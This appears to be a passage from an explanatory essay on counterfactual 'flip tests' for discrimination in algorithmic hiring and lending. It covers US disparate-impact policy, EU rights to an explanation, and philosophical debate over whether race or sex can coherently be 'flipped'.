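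For now, however, the opinion is only the executive branch's view. It is neither a statute nor a judicial decision and does not change Title VII, according to the National Law Review. The National Women's Law Center argues in its *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) that the opinion contradicts both Title VII and decades of court decisions. Private claimants and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact cases under Title VII, according to another National Law Review article.

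The EEOC is likely to offer less help than before. On 28 October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on how employers use arrest and conviction records. It has also sent a proposal to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's position complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the question for any screening tool is still whether it measures what the job requires. A flip test can help an auditor decide which tools to examine, but it can't show whether they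 meet that standard.

### Rights to an explanation in Europe

EU law gives people a way to find out why a program rejected them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. She asked for an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The EU's Court of Justice decided the case on 27 February 2025.

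The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the court or the data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests.

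This helps a rejected applicant, but it doesn't oblige a company to run a flip test. The Court gave the change in data as an example and did not say which change the company must describe. A lender that gives men extra points could still try to explain a refusal by citing the applicant's income. Because the lender must describe what it actually did, leaving out sex should be riskier, at least if sex was one of the inputs. If the program used a proxy for sex, an accurate explanation might mention the proxy without revealing that it disadvantages women.

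Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then demand a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides for one. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and access to education, but Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure.

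Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right was to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so the postponement could delay the right in practice. The latest consolidated text of the Act gives the current dates.

### The same person, another race

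But-for tests assume that it makes sense to imagine the same person with a different race or sex. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes the usual view that race caused worse treatment if the person would have been treated better had only their race been different. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) quotes a similar formula from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who says the central question in an employment case is whether the employer would have treated someone of a different race the same way if everything else were equal.

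The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that this is the wrong way to think about discrimination. She objects that changing only a job applicant's race doesn't make sense even as a thought experiment, because much of what would have to stay the same is part of what race is.

Suppose, by analogy, that someone asks how much tax an unmarried man would pay if he were married but everything else about him, including his lack of a spouse, stayed the same. The question has no answer, because having a spouse is part of being married, not an effect of it that we could remove.

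In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social relations and meanings make someone a man or a woman, rather than a shared physical trait. They think a causal diagram misrepresents sex because it shows sex as a separate item with arrows to features such as work experience, and implies that these features keep their meaning when sex changes. To take an invented example, many employers would assume that a three-year gap in a woman's CV means children and that the same gap in a man's means unemployment or illness. A test that changes the applicant's sex can keep the length of the gap fixed, but not what the gap means to the employer.

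They still think a practice can be discriminatory when it acts on one of the features that make up the social group. For example, if expectations about hair are part of what it is to be a woman in a given society, then a rule that rewards long hair acts on sex itself, whether or not hair length correlates with some other "sex" variable. Hair length would then be more than a mere proxy for sex, which is how it is usually described. But deciding which features make up the group, and which of them an employer may consider, takes social theory and moral judgement.

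In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart explain the consequences for software. Research on fairness mostly uses causal models, while research on explanations mostly looks for the closest possible world in which the decision is different. Both require a coherent account of the hypothetical change. If there is no such account of changing a person's race, then "you would have got the loan if you had been white" may be neither true nor false. They conclude that social categories often do not meet the requirements for evaluating such statements.

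*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* makes a more moderate claim that is easier to accept. It argues that every empirical test of discrimination relies on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment, though it does not reject such tests. It adds that studies of how people perceive race rarely state either theory.

### Changing the signal

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that a test can change the signal of race that a decision-maker receives without changing anyone's race. An employer who reads a CV can only infer the applicant's race from the name and other clues. Changing the name is an ordinary intervention with an ordinary effect, and it makes sense even if race is a social construction.

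This reply works well for attribute-only flips. A classifier receives race as a column of zeros and ones, and whether its output depends on that column is a fact about the software, whatever race is. "The program would have accepted this application if the entry for race had been different" is a clear claim that an auditor can check with two queries, but it is weaker than "this applicant would have been accepted if she had been white".

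The remaining difficulty is deciding what counts as a signal. Weinberger accepts that the answer depends on sociology and moral views about discrimination as well as on causation. A name seems a clear case, but a dialect, a college or a postcode is less clear. Changing hair length exposes the hiring rule only if the auditor has already decided that hair is a signal of sex. The reply also makes sense of the finding by Tonneau and colleagues that different signals of the same race shift a model's answers differently, since each test would measure the effect of one signal rather than a single effect of race.

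Treating the flip as a change in the signal that the decision-maker receives is much less help with a structural causal model. In Kusner and colleagues' law school example, the model changes a student's race and then recalculates the student's grades and test scores. No signal to the law school could have changed those grades and scores. The change could instead be applied to the thousands of signals that teachers and neighbours received over the student's life, but nobody can write down all of those changes, and many of them would have altered the student too.

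The model also keeps background factors such as "knowledge" the same. A constructivist can ask whether knowledge means the same thing for two people who grew up with different schools and expectations. Modellers could treat the result as a description of how two populations differ, as Fernandes Machado and colleagues do when they lack the assumptions for a causal claim. This avoids most of the objection but gives up the claim about the individual student that made the method attractive.

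### Comparing two different people

Matching also avoids the objection that there is no answer to what a rejected woman would have been like as a man. The comparison doesn't depend on that answer, because her counterpart in FlipTest is a different person or a generated profile. Black and colleagues say they aim to reveal patterns rather than demonstrate a causal link.

This reply limits what a flip can show. Black and colleagues introduce their method by asking whether the model would have treated an individual differently "had an individual been of a different protected status". If the counterpart is simply someone else, a flip doesn't answer that question. It shows that the classifier treated two people differently who are similar under the cost function, or at least the best available match. The classifier did treat the woman with 1,000 flying hours differently from the man with 1,600,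 but we can't infer from this how it would have treated her as a man.

Choosing a cost function raises the same dispute about what sex is. Suppose an employer hires anyone with at least four years' experience. A woman with ten-inch hair and five years' experience gets the job. Her counterpart could be a man with nine-inch hair and two years' experience, or a man with two-inch hair and five years' experience.

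| Features in the squared L1 cost | Man with nine-inch hair | Man with two-inch hair |
|---|---|---|
| Hair length and experience | 16 | 64 |
| Experience only | 9 | 0 |

If hair length counts in the matching, the first man is the woman's closer match. The employer rejects him, so she is in the positive flipset and seems to have benefited from her sex, although the employer's rule uses only experience. If hair length doesn't count, the second man is her closer match and there is no flip.

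An auditor who thinks long hair is part of being a woman in this society has a reason not to match people on hair length, since doing so would pair a long-haired woman with a very unusual man. Another auditor might match on it because they regard hair as a personal choice. Neither can use the test's results to settle the question, because when a classifier satisfies demographic parity, some matching always removes every flip.
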